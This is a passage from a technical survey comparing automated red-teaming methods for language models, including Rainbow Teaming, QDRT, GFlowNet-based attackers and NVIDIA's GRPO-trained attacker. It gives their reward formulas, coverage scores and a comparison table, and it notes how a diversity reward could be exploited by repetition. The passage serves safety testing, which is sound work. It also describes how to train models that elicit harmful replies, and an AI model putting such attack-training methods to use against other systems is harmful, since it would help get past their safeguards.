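A full grid can also exaggerate coverage. The program files each prompt under the category and style it requested, and no classifier checks that the rewritten prompt fits them. A cell can also cover several attack modes but keeps only one prompt.

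Rainbow Teaming's larger weakness is that it searches only the categories on its list. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, a model trained to refuse Rainbow Teaming's attacks still failed on 83% of the prompts from Stable-GFlowNet and 64% of those from an ordinary GFlowNet. Besides gaps in the list, the quality of Rainbow Teaming's prompts may have contributed to these failures.

Wang and colleagues combine an archive with trained attackers in Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT). Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. As described earlier, each attacker gets its own share of the styles. In each training step, an attacker receives a category and a style, and its reward is the average of

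P(right category) · P(right style) · harm

over the tested model's replies. If these three numbers are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9, the reward is 0.36. The buffer of past prompts has a separate section for each cell, so prompts from an easy cell can't push out those from a difficult one. The attackers train with the GFlowNet loss.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. Coverage is the share of cells with at least one prompt, whether or not the prompt works. The quality-diversity score is the sum of each cell's highest harm score, so it can't exceed 154.

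| Method | Coverage | Quality-diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 32.1 |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 64.2 |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 80.2 |
| Imitation only, with a requested category and style | 75% | 64.0 |
| QDRT with four attackers | 96% | 102.2 |

GFlowNet and QDRT both average a harm score of about 0.7 per filled cell, so QDRT's total is higher because it fills more cells, not because its attacks are stronger. The attacker in the fourth row only imitated existing prompts, yet it covered as many cells as the GFlowNet attacker did after reinforcement learning. So telling an attacker which category and style to use provides a lot of coverage by itself.

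QDRT has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on the same categories that the score counts. When Wang and colleagues had a different language model relabel the styles, QDRT still led GFlowNet, 96.2 to 71.7. That makes it unlikely that QDRT had only learned the quirks of one judge. However, the new labels came from the same list of styles, and Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested how much the results depend on that list.

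The number of attackers mattered less. On Gemma-2-9B, the score rose from 91.3 with two attackers to 93.9 with four and 99.6 with eight.

### Variety in the instructions

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, which researchers at NVIDIA published in April 2026, the attacker also gets most of its variety from its instructions. For each goal, a large language model generates 100 specific examples of the goal and 20 ways to disguise a request, which combine into up to 2,000 instructions. The attacker, based on the small model Qwen3-8B, then trains with GRPO to turn these instructions into working attacks.

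Training raised the attacking model's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it had trained on. On new goals, where a separate set of automatic detectors decided which attacks worked, the rate rose from 21% to 29%. The trained model's successful attacks were slightly less varied than the untrained model's.

The researchers then added a reward for diversity. They compared each new attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model and gave a higher reward for a lower average similarity. They report two runs with very different results:

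| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Tested model and judge during training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12b-it |
| Passes through the training data | 1 | 3 |
| Success on training goals | Slightly lower | Close to zero |
| Other results | More success on new goals and more varied attacks | Training collapsed |

The researchers couldn't explain the collapse but suggested that more tuning might prevent it. The runs differ in the tested model, the judge and the length of training, so any of these could be responsible.

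The diversity reward may be part of the problem because it compares new attacks with a fixed set but not with each other. An attacker can therefore earn the full diversity reward by repeating one prompt unlike anything in the set. The balance between the two rewards may also be wrong. The reported reward for success was 0.2 in both runs, compared with 1.0 in the main experiments. If 0.2 isn't a misprint, lowering the average similarity by 0.2 would earn as much as a successful attack, since the two rewards had equal weight.

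SVGD's repulsion does compare the current particles with each other, so it wouldn't reward this kind of repetition, though its strength needs tuning too.

### The methods side by side

The table includes SVGD on prompts for comparison. "Attacker only" means a method needs gradients with respect to the attacker's weights but not through the judge or the tested model.

| Method | What pushes for diversity | Gradients needed | Can it reach unseen modes? | Who or what defines difference? | Cost |
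|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVGD on prompts | Repulsion between particles | The target density's, or a substitute | Rarely, if the valleys between modes are deep | The chosen kernel | A gradient or reward estimate for every particle at each step |
| GFlowNet | A loss that lowers the probability of overused prompts | Attacker only | Only if the attacker happens to sample them | Nothing directly, since the target density sets each prompt's share | About 44 hours against Llama-2-7b-chat |
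| Stable-GFlowNet | The same, through pairs of prompts | Attacker only | As for GFlowNet, but with fewer limits on wording | As for GFlowNet | About the same as GFlowNet |
| Active Attacks | Training that removes the reward for known attacks | Attacker and tested model, separately | Yes, once training has blocked the easier ones | How the tested model generalises from its training | 6% more time than GFlowNet |
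| DiveR-CT | A bonus for distance from similar past prompts | Attacker only | Yes, if some of the new prompts work | An embedding model | As many updates as ordinary reinforcement learning |
| Rainbow Teaming | A separate cell for each category and style | None | Mostly those that fit the listed categories | The people who write the list | 2,000 rounds of rewriting and judging |
| QDRT | Separate cells and assigned styles | Attackers only | Mostly those that fit the listed categories | The people who write the list | 48 hours in parallel, compared with 112 for GFlowNet |
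| NVIDIA's general-purpose attacker | Varied instructions | Attacker only | Mostly those that the instructions suggest | The language model that writes the instructions | One training run for many goals |
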